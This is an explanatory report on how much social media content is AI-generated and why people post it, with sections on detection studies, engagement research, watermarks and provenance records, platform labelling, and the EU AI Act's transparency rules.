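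This pattern is weaker on LinkedIn. Posts there were 1.35 times as likely to be AI-generated as comments, but comments were slightly more likely to be AI-generated than posts of the same length. These results leave out comments under 50 words, so they don't show how many LinkedIn comments overall are AI-generated.

*More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the share of social media content GPTZero flagged as AI-generated rose from about 10% early in 2026 to 19% by July, then settled between 18% and 19%. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the early one covered LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and the later one added Facebook and YouTube. Facebook raises the average and YouTube lowers it, by amounts that depend on how much users scrolled on each site. The rise on LinkedIn alone is better evidence of growth, though GPTZero's extension may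 have gained users with different feeds between March and July.

### Machine-written comments on Reddit, 2022 to 2024

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) is the most detailed academic study of a platform other than LinkedIn. It covers an earlier period, from January 2022 to December 2024, and includes everything people posted in 51 of Reddit's largest communities, about 38 million comments and 4 million opening posts. The study sorts the communities into five kinds: information seeking, social support, discussion, identity and chit-chat.

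Researchers have used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training on Reddit text, to identify AI-generated posts. It uses a small language model to calculate how probable a text is, then compares this with the probability of slightly altered versions. Chatbot text tends to be more probable than its altered versions because chatbots pick likely words. The difference is usually smaller for human text.

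La Cava and colleagues dropped any text under 250 tokens (roughly 190 English words), which left 9 million comments, less than a quarter of the original set. They counted a comment as machine-generated only if the estimated probability was at least 99%. A threshold that high misses a lot of machine text, so the results are closer to a minimum for long comments than to a best estimate.

Machine-generated comments were rare overall but reached several per cent in some communities. The highest monthly share in each category was:

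| Category | Community | Month | Share of long comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | February 2023 | 8.46% |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 | 7.69% |
| Information seeking | r/askscience | July 2023 | 6.33% |
| Chit-chat | r/funny | May 2023 | 3.13% |
| Discussion | r/politics | September 2023 | 1.28% |

Teenagers' use of machine-generated text peaked three months after ChatGPT's release and stayed high throughout the period. People also used chatbots on r/askscience, possibly because a chatbot can produce a plausible answer with little effort. Communities about suicide and mental health had very little machine-generated text, even though they belong to the social support category. In many communities, a small fraction of users produced much of the machine-generated text.

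According to the abstract, machine-generated text is more common in technical knowledge and social support communities, but the counts only partly support this. Social support communities accounted for half of the long comments but 27% of those detected as machine-generated, so a long comment there was less likely than average to be flagged. Identity communities accounted for 7% of the comments and 18% of the detections. The social support communities with the most machine-generated text were not typical of that category.

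All five peaks fell in 2023, even though the models were better and more widely used in 2024. The novelty may have worn off, moderators may have got better at removing the comments, or Fast-DetectGPT may have caught less of the newer models' output. The peaks alone don't show which of these explanations apply. The study's figures can't be combined with Pangram's 2026 figures to plot a growth curve, because the detectors, communities and length limits all differ.

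La Cava and colleagues also compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of machine-generated and human comments. For each community and month, they compared the machine-generated comments with 1,000 random samples of human comments, each the same size as the machine-generated set. Comparing within one community and month matters because a comment on r/funny can get far more votes than an equally good one in a small forum. The machine-generated comments scored about as well as the human ones, and in a few cases better. The machine-generated comments also used more language that expressed warmth or gave the other person status, as chatbots tend to.

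Many voters may not have noticed that a model wrote the comment, so equal scores don't show that Reddit users are happy to read machine text.

### Images and video

Nobody has published a count of AI-generated images and video comparable to the text studies. Counting labels wouldn't work, because platforms label only part of the AI-generated material people upload. Researchers have mostly had people look at posts one by one, which limits them to small samples.

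The clearest audit is *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. In June 2025, the researchers searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #pope, #health and #history. None was specific to AI content. Annotators who knew the local languages examined the top 30 results for each search and recorded whether each post contained imagery made wholly or partly with generative AI.

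About a quarter of the TikTok results in the audit contained AI-generated content, while annotators found only 13 such posts on Instagram. More than 80% of the AI content was photorealistic. Accounts that specialise in automated AI content posted over 80% of the AI material on TikTok and over 15% of it on Instagram, so a fairly small group of prolific publishers can fill a large part of a results page.

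*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier audit as finding roughly 25% across Instagram and TikTok, but that figure is for TikTok alone. The paper's own audit of 10,722 posts can't be used to update the figure, because the researchers collected posts partly by searching for AI-related keywords.

Stanusch and colleagues used search results because they vary less from person to person than TikTok's recommendation feed, which depends on what each user has watched. But people spend much of their time on TikTok watching that feed, and its share of AI-generated content may differ from the quarter found in search results for #history.

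Another way to estimate exposure is to open a new account with no viewing history. PPC Land cites research in which 21% of the videos that YouTube Shorts showed to new users were AI slop. "Slop" implies low quality as well as AI origin, so the total share of AI-generated videos may have been higher. A regular user's feed could look very different.

### Published, seen, and seen by whom?

The AI-generated share of published posts can differ greatly from the AI-generated share of posts people see, because feeds show some posts to millions and others to almost nobody. Platforms also block some material before it appears. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Fortune (2026), and the shares above don't count them.

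AI-generated posts would make up a smaller share of what people see than of what they publish if feeds buried them. Some AI content clearly reaches an audience. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* reports that 43,000 mostly AI-made TikTok posts drew 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 each. A few hits could account for most of those views, and without a comparable average for human-made videos, it is unclear whether the AI posts did unusually well.

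The extension data are closer to what people see, which is their main advantage over a search or a database. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* points out that earlier counts left open the possibility that most AI text sat on pages nobody read. Posts in Pangram's data had at least appeared on somebody's screen.

Pangram counted each post once, no matter how many of its users saw it. Suppose the users see 100 different posts, 40 of them AI-generated. If each AI-generated post reaches 5 users and each human post reaches 10, the AI-generated posts get 200 of the 800 views, or 25%. If AI-generated posts reached more users than human ones on average, their share of views would be above 40%. GPTZero also reports distinct posts, so neither firm has measured how much of what people read is AI-generated.

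The users who install these extensions are also unusual. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that its figures are probably a "lower bound", because someone who installs an AI detector is more likely to block or mute people who post AI content. That is plausible. One GPTZero user, a software engineer in Manchester, told Bloomberg that he doesn't open posts the tool flags, so a feed that adapts to his behaviour might show him fewer of them over time.

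Extension users could instead see more AI-generated posts than ordinary users, because people may install a detector when their feeds are full of such posts. They probably also follow more people in technology, who may use AI more. No published comparison with ordinary users shows which effect is larger, so calling the figure a lower bound is a guess. The extensions also run in the Chrome browser and miss whatever people read in phone apps.

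### The rest of the web

Studies of web pages provide a rough comparison for social media. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, up from about 1% in 2021. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The two figures measure different things. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for false flags and missed AI text and weighted their sample to represent the crawlable web.

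Both samples contain many pages that are older than ChatGPT, whereas a social media feed is mostly new. Pages published after ChatGPT's release are therefore a fairer comparison. Pew flagged more than a third of them, a share close to LinkedIn's and well above Reddit's.

Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many other sites link to them and how important those linking sites are. AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the best connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Well-connected sites probably get more visits, so a page that someone reads is probably less likely to contain AI text than a page picked at random from the web.

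## Why people publish AI-generated posts

Generated posts take so little effort to make that they can be worth publishing even if they do badly. People also use models to save time or to help them write in a second language. But the people who run accounts that publish hundreds of generated posts mostly want views, and sometimes money.

### Why volume can pay

Suppose someone has 20 hours a week to make videos and counts a video as a hit if it passes 100,000 views. A handmade video takes 10 hours and has a 5% chance of being a hit. A generated one takes 15 minutes and has a 1% chance.

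| | Handmade | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Videos per week | 2 | 80 |
| Chance that each is a hit | 5% | 1% |
| Expected hits per week | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one hit in a week | 10% | 55% |

Each generated video is a fifth as likely to succeed, but the creator can expect eight times as many hits. Since they can publish 40 times as many videos, generating them gives more hits unless the chance per video falls below a fortieth of the handmade one, or 0.125%. (The last row assumes that hits are independent. Eighty versions of the same joke might all fail together.)

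Generating video costs more than generating text, which is almost free. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 10,289 AI-generated TikTok videos would cost between $8,100 and $25,800 at the rates model providers charged in late 2025, or about $0.80 to $2.50 per video. Making eighty videos a week would then cost $63 to $200, which is expensive for a hobby unless it earns money.

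The example also assumes that a generated post does much worse than a handmade one. On LinkedIn, that doesn't seem to be true.

### AI writing and engagement on LinkedIn

In a November 2026 study, Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors for AI writing. Their main analysis compares posts by the same author, because someone with 50,000 followers will get more likes than someone with 200, whether or not AI writes the posts. This comparison needs at least two posts per author, which leaves 559,149 posts by 106,968 people.

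When a post's AI score was 0.1 higher than its author's average, on a scale from 0 to 1, it received 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments) and 1.9% more comments. These differences are small. For the median post, which had 76 reactions and comments, 1.5% is about one more. Even a move across the whole scale would correspond to only about 16% more engagement.

Among authors with similar follower counts, those who used AI more, as measured by a 0.1 higher average AI score, received about 1.4% less engagement per post. They had fewer reactions but over 13% more comments. The study counted comments without checking who or what wrote them, so the extra comments don't show that more people took part.

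Wu and colleagues then asked why an author's more AI-like posts got more engagement. They measured ten features of each post and calculated how much of the association between AI score and engagement each could account for. They multiplied how much the feature changes as the AI score rises by how strongly the feature is associated with engagement when the score and the other features stay fixed. For length, measured on a logarithmic scale, this gives 0.291 × 0.31, or about 0.09, which is about 60% of the whole association of 0.152.

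| Features | Share of the association with engagement |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 59.9% |
| Fewer links | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | 4.8% |
| Bullets, emoji and hashtags | −3.2% |
| Positive or negative tone | −3.1% |
| All ten features | 92.4% |

A post twice as long as the author's other posts got 24% more engagement, and a post with a link got 17% less. Once the study accounted for all ten features, the AI score had no clear association with engagement, although it still had a small association with comments. This gives little sign that readers prefer a chatbot's phrasing. An author who wrote longer posts by hand and left out the links might get just as much engagement.

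Requests for engagement matter less than people often assume, mainly because they are rare. Posts with a request for comments, such as "Comment 'TRUST' and I'll send it to you", received many more comments but made up only 3.1% of the total. Posts with higher AI scores were slightly more likely to include such requests.

### Does AI cause the extra engagement?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational, and self-selection could produce the same result. They suggest that authors who care more about a post going viral may be more likely to use AI on it. Comparing posts by the same author controls for lasting differences between people but not for differences between that author's posts.

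A consultant might share four articles in a month, each with a short comment and a link, and then announce a new job. Because the announcement matters to her, she has a chatbot help her write a 200-word post. It gets far more engagement than the articles did, and would have done so with any wording. In the data, her most AI-like post is also her longest, has no link and has the most engagement.

The detector also gives fairly high scores to polished human prose, which could produce the same pattern. One way to test this would be to compare engagement on each author's high- and low-scoring posts from before ChatGPT. If the high-scoring posts did better then too, AI could not be the reason.

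The study also tracked 44,936 authors. It split the period between each author's first and last post in half, then compared authors by how much their average AI score changed between the two halves.

| Change from first half to second | Score rose by 0.1 or more (6,616 authors) | Score changed by less than 0.02 (9,460) | Score fell by 0.1 or more (6,314) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
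| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Words per post | +6.8% | +1.3% | −4.1% |
| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |

The two groups are suspiciously alike, which weakens the apparent evidence that taking up AI helps and giving it up hurts. They are almost the same size, and the average score rose from 0.412 to 0.579 in one and fell from 0.580 to 0.414 in the other. Ordinary variation between posts could produce much of this pattern, especially as the median author had only seven posts, so many of these people may not have changed their habits.

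The gain from rising AI use is also less consistent than the loss from falling use. Authors whose AI-use scores rose gained 3.7% in engagement compared with authors whose scores barely changed, but this gain shrank to 0.9%, indistinguishable from zero, when the analysis included authors with only two or three posts. Posting frequency is hard to interpret because authors whose scores fell also posted more often than before.

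Someone who starts looking for clients may post more, write longer posts, answer every comment and begin using ChatGPT in the same month. Only an experiment that assigned AI help at random could separate its effect from those of the other changes. An author who sees the longer, AI-assisted posts do better has a reason to keep using the tool, even if it didn't cause the improvement. Most of the readers probably didn't know AI was involved, and people can react differently when they do know.

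### More videos, the same number of views

Volume matters more in the best study of AI video, *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used internal data from a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The paper doesn't name the platform, but four members of the team work at Kuaishou, a large Chinese video company. The data come from one channel, Local Life, where the platform introduced its own AI video tool in early 2024. By mid-2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators had adopted the tool, and AI-generated videos made up about 30% of uploads.

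The researchers matched creators who first used the tool in late March 2025 with similar creators who never used it, forming 2,497 pairs. The creators in each pair shared the same city, content category and type of account, and matched as closely as possible on followers, past uploads and past views. Over the next two months, the AI users typically uploaded about four more videos than their counterparts. The two groups' total views were about the same, counting only views that lasted at least seven seconds or to the end of the video.

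These creators therefore gained no audience from their extra videos. They may have saved time, which the study didn't measure. Their accounts were also very small, with about 15 followers on average, so the result may not apply to professional operations. Some of their views came from videos they still made without the tool.

Viewers liked the AI-generated videos less. Across 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, people watched AI-generated videos past seven seconds, or to the end if they were shorter, 7.6 percentage points less often than other videos. They finished them 2.7 points less often, even though AI-generated videos averaged 21 seconds and the others 41. Shorter videos should be easier to finish, so the difference in completion may understate the gap in preference.

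The labels may miss many AI-generated videos, because Shi and colleagues counted a video as AI-generated only if the creator had used the platform's own tool. An outside detector flagged 24% of a sample of unlabelled videos, and it caught only 69% of the labelled ones. If it never flagged human work by mistake, about 35% of the unlabelled videos would be AI-generated. Mislabelling of this kind would usually make the two groups look more alike than they are, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

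Some evidence from TikTok points the other way. In their earlier audit of search results, Stanusch and colleagues found that users sent posts with AI imagery to other people about 1.15 times as often as other posts. However, search results mostly exclude videos that failed, so they don't represent all posts.

### Why the flood didn't reach viewers

The platform's ranking system showed AI-generated videos to fewer people. In 178,854 matched pairs, an AI-generated video typically appeared on screen 59 fewer times in its first month than its match, and got most of its exposure sooner.

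The gap also widened as supply grew. In a year of daily data covering about 118 million videos, after AI-generated uploads increased, the median exposure of new ones fell and more of them were shown ten times or fewer. This held when Shi and colleagues controlled for how much viewers liked AI-generated videos at the time. The timing supports the idea that the extra supply reduced exposure, but it doesn't prove it, because something else could have changed first.

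Meanwhile, viewers kept watching as before. The share of videos they stuck with or finished stayed about level as AI uploads increased.

A feed that ranks videos by predicted reactions would produce this result. Suppose the system picks the 50 videos a viewer watches each day from 1,000 candidates. If creators add 1,000 generated videos and only 10 have better predicted reactions than the current selection, those 10 replace 10 of the 50. The other 990 reach only the few viewers the system tests them on.

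The 1% chance of a hit in the example above will fall if thousands of creators do the same, because they compete for the same places in the feed. On the Chinese platform, total engagement rose much less with additional AI-generated videos than with additional human-made ones.

A large rise in AI-generated uploads doesn't have to cause a similar rise in what people see, or a worse feed, but this depends on how posts are ranked. Shi and colleagues compared two versions of a ranking system, and the one that relied on reactions from the whole population showed people fewer AI-generated videos than the one that relied on each person's own reactions. Listing comments in the order they were posted does nothing to limit how many AI-generated ones people see. A ranking system that measures only whether people watch a video also can't filter out videos that they watch to the end and then regret.

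The study does not report whether viewers posted or commented less. Its averages also leave out anyone who stopped using the channel, because they had no viewing to measure.

### Payment for views

Views are worth more when a platform pays for them, as TikTok does through its Creator Rewards Program. The program is open to adults with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. According to The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026), only videos longer than a minute qualify, and the payment depends on originality, watch time, search value and engagement. When TikTok introduced these rules in March 2024, it said it did not want to favour accounts that post too many videos.

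Published pay rates are approximate. *TikTok vs Reels vs Shorts* (2026), from the public relations news site Everything-PR, lists $0.40 to $1.00 per 1,000 qualifying views on TikTok, $0.03 to $0.10 on YouTube Shorts, and no share of advertising revenue on Instagram Reels. At late-2025 prices of $0.08 to $0.40 per second, a one-minute generated video cost $4.80 to $24 and would need between 4,800 and 60,000 qualifying TikTok views to cover that. Most videos don't become hits, but one that did would easily earn back its cost.

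YouTube still allows AI-generated videos but sets conditions for paying their makers (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). In July 2026, it listed three kinds of content that can cost a channel its income and described this as a clarification of existing rules (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*). In December, it also restricted payment for AI-generated music, though the rule seems narrower than the complete ban suggested by the headline *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). *YouTube Tightens Subscription-Payout Rules for Fully AI-Generated Music* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that the rule excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, that music with a human contribution may still qualify, and that the rule doesn't settle every other form of payment.

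### Accounts built for volume

People were publishing AI-generated content in bulk before good video generators existed. In 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein described Facebook pages, some run by spammers and scammers, that posted large numbers of AI-generated images to build an audience.

From 13 August to 13 September 2025, Stanusch and colleagues followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated content. They call these "agentic AI accounts" and describe production as largely automated. They inferred this from the volume and repetition of posts, so a person may still have approved each post on some accounts. About two-thirds of the accounts were created in 2025. The busiest uploaded 374 videos in the month, and one account posted 70 in a day.

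Accounts that posted more did not reliably get more views. The correlation between posts and views was only 0.20, and none of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed. Five of the ten busiest averaged under 2,500 views per post. The most viewed account drew 98 million views in the month, and 40 of its videos passed 10,000 views. The odds of success are probably worse than in this sample, because the researchers found the accounts through TikTok's recommendation feed, where an account that nobody watches rarely appears.

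Only 13% of the posts met the requirements for direct payment from TikTok. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers for the rewards programme, and 89 of those also had enough views. The main obstacle was length, since most clips lasted five to eight seconds, about what a video model produced in one go. Some creators joined clips together to make longer videos. One video told a 35-second story about a cat rescuing children who fall into a hole, then told it again with different footage.

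Other income was uncertain too. Twelve accounts carried advertising or sponsored content, and views dropped sharply for two of them after they promoted health products. Thirty-eight accounts linked to AI tools or to paid courses on making viral videos. These accounts appeal to people who hope to earn money from AI videos, and their customers may keep publishing long after it stops being profitable.

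### The platforms' own tools

Platforms also encourage people to make AI-generated content. In autumn 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched its Sora app, two feeds made up entirely of AI-generated videos. Both let people generate videos for free at the time, and Vibes suggested prompts, so publishing a video took only a few taps. Free tools also let people keep trying after repeated failures, when the cost might otherwise make them stop.

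By late 2026, platforms were expanding some AI tools and restricting how people used others. In November, TikTok gave advertisers the latest version of Seedance, a video model, through its Symphony service (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools*). Within two weeks, it announced new AI transparency measures and protections for creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). TikTok has also complained that AI-generated spam "crowds out original creators" (TechRadar, *TikTok says AI-generated spam ‘crowds out original creators’*). Offering AI video tools is compatible with this complaint if TikTok objects only to spam, but the same kind of model can make both adverts and spam videos.

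Instagram removed an option that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles, and Snapchat said it would no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists these and similar changes and concludes that platforms overestimated people's enthusiasm for AI features. Snapchat's rule may discourage bulk publishing more than a cut in payments would, because most of the TikTok videos in the 2025 study didn't qualify for payment, and all of them depended on the feed to reach viewers.

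## Watermarks, provenance records and labels

Snapchat can keep wholly AI-generated videos out of its recommendations only if it can recognise them. Detectors that judge a post by its content make mistakes, so AI companies also have their generators mark files in ways that other software can detect. The marks help only if they are still in the file when it is uploaded and the platform checks for them. In a September 2026 test, four large platforms labelled 61% of the AI-generated images and videos that researchers uploaded.

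### One image, from the generator to the viewer

For that test, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a hyperrealistic image of a person walking down a street. They gave nine other AI tools similar requests for images, videos or both, and posted the results publicly from empty accounts. The ChatGPT image had no visible watermark, but it carried two hidden marks.

One was a provenance record in the C2PA format, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. Platforms often call these records Content Credentials. A tool creates one in four steps:

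1. It writes down some facts about the file, such as which program made it and that a generative model produced the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short code that will almost certainly come out different if anyone alters the data.
3. It combines the facts with the hash and signs them with a secret key that belongs to the company.
4. It stores the signed record in the file, alongside the picture.

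A platform can check the signature against the company's public certificate and compute the hash again. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails. Editing software that supports C2PA can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file contains its own history. The signature shows who vouched for the record, so if OpenAI signed a record saying that ChatGPT made the image, there is good reason to believe it.

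A provenance record is hard to forge but easy to remove. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file without the record. Many websites and messaging apps also discard metadata when they compress a picture. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a person took the photograph.

The other mark was SynthID, a watermark that Google developed and puts in the pixels themselves. Google trained two neural networks together, one to make changes all over the image that are too slight for people to notice, and the other to recognise them. During training, the developers crop, compress and recolour the marked images before passing them to the second network, so the networks learn a pattern that survives these changes. The pattern usually survives a screenshot, but heavy editing or having another model redraw the picture can weaken it.

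Reading a watermark requires the matching detector. Google lets people check for SynthID through its Gemini chatbot, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in an image from the AI company Runway. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, for pictures from its Muse Image model. It is meant to survive cropping, resizing and screenshots, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. A platform may need several detectors to recognise every company's images.

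Both marks were still in the ChatGPT image when it reached the platforms. Instagram and X labelled it within 24 hours. TikTok did not, although it says it reads C2PA data and it labelled the C2PA-marked files from Gemini and Grok.

Platforms generally drop the original metadata when they process an upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again where they could and found most of the provenance signals gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Someone who saves the ChatGPT image from X and posts it elsewhere will probably upload a file with the watermark but no C2PA record, and a platform that checks only for C2PA would miss it. TikTok reduces this problem by writing its own AI label into the files people download, and YouTube did the same for some of the test videos.

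| Step | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The tool signs it and stores it in the file | The tool spreads it through the pixels |
| Screenshot before posting | Disappears | Usually survives |
| Platform's check | Works if the platform reads C2PA | Works if the platform has the detector |
| Platform's processing | Usually disappears | Survived in the test |
| Download and repost | Absent unless the platform added a new one | Usually still there |

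Across all ten tools, Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, for a total of 36 of 59. Missing marks explain little of the shortfall, because only the two files from the video company Luma had no machine-readable signal. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads that had one, or 65%. X, for example, labelled none of the four files from Adobe and CapCut, although all four had valid C2PA records.

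Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video, so both platforms must have used something other than standard metadata. They may have recognised Luma's visible logo or used a detector that analyses the content itself, as YouTube has done since May 2026.

### Why plain text is the hardest case

When someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a LinkedIn post, only the characters are copied, so there is no file to hold metadata about where the text came from.

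A watermark for text has to be in the choice of words. Researchers at the University of Maryland published a simple method in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the previous word determine a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then leans slightly towards green words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often parts of words.) Ordinary text should be about half green, so if *g* of *n* words are green, the evidence for a watermark is

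z = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, a 200-word post has 140 green words and a z of 5.7. Far fewer than one in a million ordinary posts of that length would score that high. A 20-word comment has 14 green words and a z of 1.8. About 6% of ordinary 20-word comments would have at least as many green words, so the count is nearly useless at that length.

Rewriting also weakens the watermark. If the author replaces half the words in the 200-word post, the expected number of green words falls to about 120. One ordinary post in 350 would contain at least that many by chance, which is too many false matches for a platform that scans millions of posts. The actual drop in green words would be larger, because changing a word also changes the division for the next word. Translating the post or asking a second chatbot to rephrase it could remove the watermark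 almost completely.

Text is harder to watermark than images, because a generator can adjust millions of pixels without anyone noticing but has far fewer choices of words. In some sentences it has almost none, since a model that gives a date or quotes a law can't change the words to suit the watermark. Google uses a related method, also called SynthID, for text from Gemini, but its check doesn't recognise text from other companies' chatbots. People who run an open model on their own computers can turn the watermark off. For written posts, platforms therefore still depend mainly on text detectors and on authors admitting that they used AI.

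### Labels, reports and filters

Either the creator or the platform may label a post as AI-generated, and users can report posts or filter what they see. These controls rely on different information.

| Control | Who acts | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Creator-declared label | The person who posts | Honesty and knowledge of the rules |
| Platform-applied label | The platform's software | Metadata, watermarks or a detector |
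| User report | A viewer | The viewer's opinion of the post |
| Viewer filter | A viewer, through a setting | Usually the platform's own labels or classification |

Platforms differ in what they ask creators to label. In August 2026, TikTok required a label on realistic-looking scenes or people and accepted a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead. YouTube's rule covered photorealistic content that AI had generated or meaningfully altered. Instagram's rule covered photorealistic video and realistic audio but not still images. X offered a label but didn't require it. An obviously fantastical AI-generated cartoon could therefore go unlabelled on all four without breaking a rule, so a missing label doesn't mean a person made the post.

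Labels are also easy to overlook. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of the labelled Instagram posts they collected, and 18% of the labelled YouTube posts, showed the label only in the description, one or two clicks away. All the labels on the TikTok and X posts were immediately visible.

Platforms as a whole have done less than these four. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the spring 2025 policies of 40 popular platforms. About a third had no explicit rules on AI-generated content and left it to their general moderation policies. Only 18 described labelling it. Others limited payment for it, or gave users ways to learn about it and control how much they saw.

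LinkedIn has relied more on user reports. On 30 July 2026, it added "Seems like AI slop" to the options menu on posts. Hari Srinivasan, its chief product officer, said that slop was hard to define and that the reports would help the company tune its models. LinkedIn also replaced "enhance your post", an AI rewriting tool, with one that proofreads a post without changing the author's voice.

More than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). That gives LinkedIn many reports to learn from, but they come from less than 0.1% of its 1.3 billion registered members. Srinivasan also announced that views of slop had fallen by 40% from a few weeks earlier. This suggests that the feed now shows people less of it, but LinkedIn decides what counts as slop and was changing its models at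 the time. It has not published how often it wrongly demotes a post.

Clicking the button records an opinion about quality, and professional editors barely agreed on which texts were slop. Some users will click on any post with an em dash, and others may click because they dislike the author. LinkedIn can reduce this problem by looking for agreement among many people, but a person who writes like a chatbot could still lose readers.

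With automated comments, LinkedIn can look at how an account behaves as well as what it writes. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of comment attempts every day, and Srinivasan separately counted "billions" of other automation attempts, such as posting at scale, over a couple of months. Fortune's headline applied the "billions" figure to comments alone. Neither number shows how many automated comments get through.

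Users of some other platforms can ask to see less AI content. In autumn 2025, Pinterest added a setting to show fewer AI-generated images in categories such as beauty and art, and TikTok announced a slider for the amount of AI-generated video in the main feed. Both reduce AI content but don't promise to remove it. In July 2026, Substack added a button that lets readers run Pangram's detector on a post or comment. This helps readers who already doubt a text, but it doesn't remove AI content from the feed.

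A filter can hide only the AI-generated content that the platform has recognised. Suppose 25 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-generated and the platform has labelled half of them. Hiding every labelled video would leave about 12 AI-generated videos among 87, or 14%. The viewer would see fewer AI-generated videos, but all the remaining ones would be unlabelled, so the viewer might trust them more.

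### What the law requires

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It puts duties on providers, the companies that offer AI tools under their own name, such as OpenAI, and on deployers, the people and organisations that use the tools professionally. The European Commission explains how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

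Providers must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their tools produce, and must make available a way to detect them. Tools on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This grace period did not cover deployers' duties.

The marking rule applies only as far as is technically feasible, which matters most for text. It also exempts very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, and ordinary editing. A chatbot that corrects the grammar in a non-native speaker's story doesn't have to mark the result, but one that rewrites the story with a new structure and meaning does. In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to comply and generally calls for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

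Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, which the law defines as AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The Commission interprets this to include realistic scenes that could plausibly have happened, but not a scene of mice arguing about cheese. The hidden mark doesn't satisfy the labeling duty, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special software.

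The label rule for text is much narrower. It covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must deal with the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check isn't enough.

| Post | Does the person or organisation that posts it have to label it under Article 50? |
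|---|---|
| Someone shares a deepfake of a politician in a personal capacity | No, though the tool must mark the file |
| A creator with regular income from videos posts a realistic fake flood | Yes |
| A company posts unreviewed AI-written health advice | Yes |
| The company has an expert check the advice and takes responsibility for it | No |
| A consultant posts an AI-written story about a first job | Probably not, because the subject isn't of public interest |

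Most ordinary social media posts therefore fall outside the labelling duty. The personal exemption is also wider than in an earlier draft, which, according to Conventus Law, did not exempt someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The July text exempts deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. But anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, so the duty would cover many of the accounts that publish AI videos for income.

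Article 50 also requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's examples include bots on social networks. A system that answers comments on its own should therefore disclose that it is AI, but a person who pastes a chatbot's reply into a thread doesn't trigger this rule. Companies that breach Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

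Under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer of the AI that made them. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the act doesn't oblige them to. Their duties come mainly from an earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example to elections and public security. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do this, but platforms can choose other measures, so an unlabelled deepfake isn't automatically a breach.

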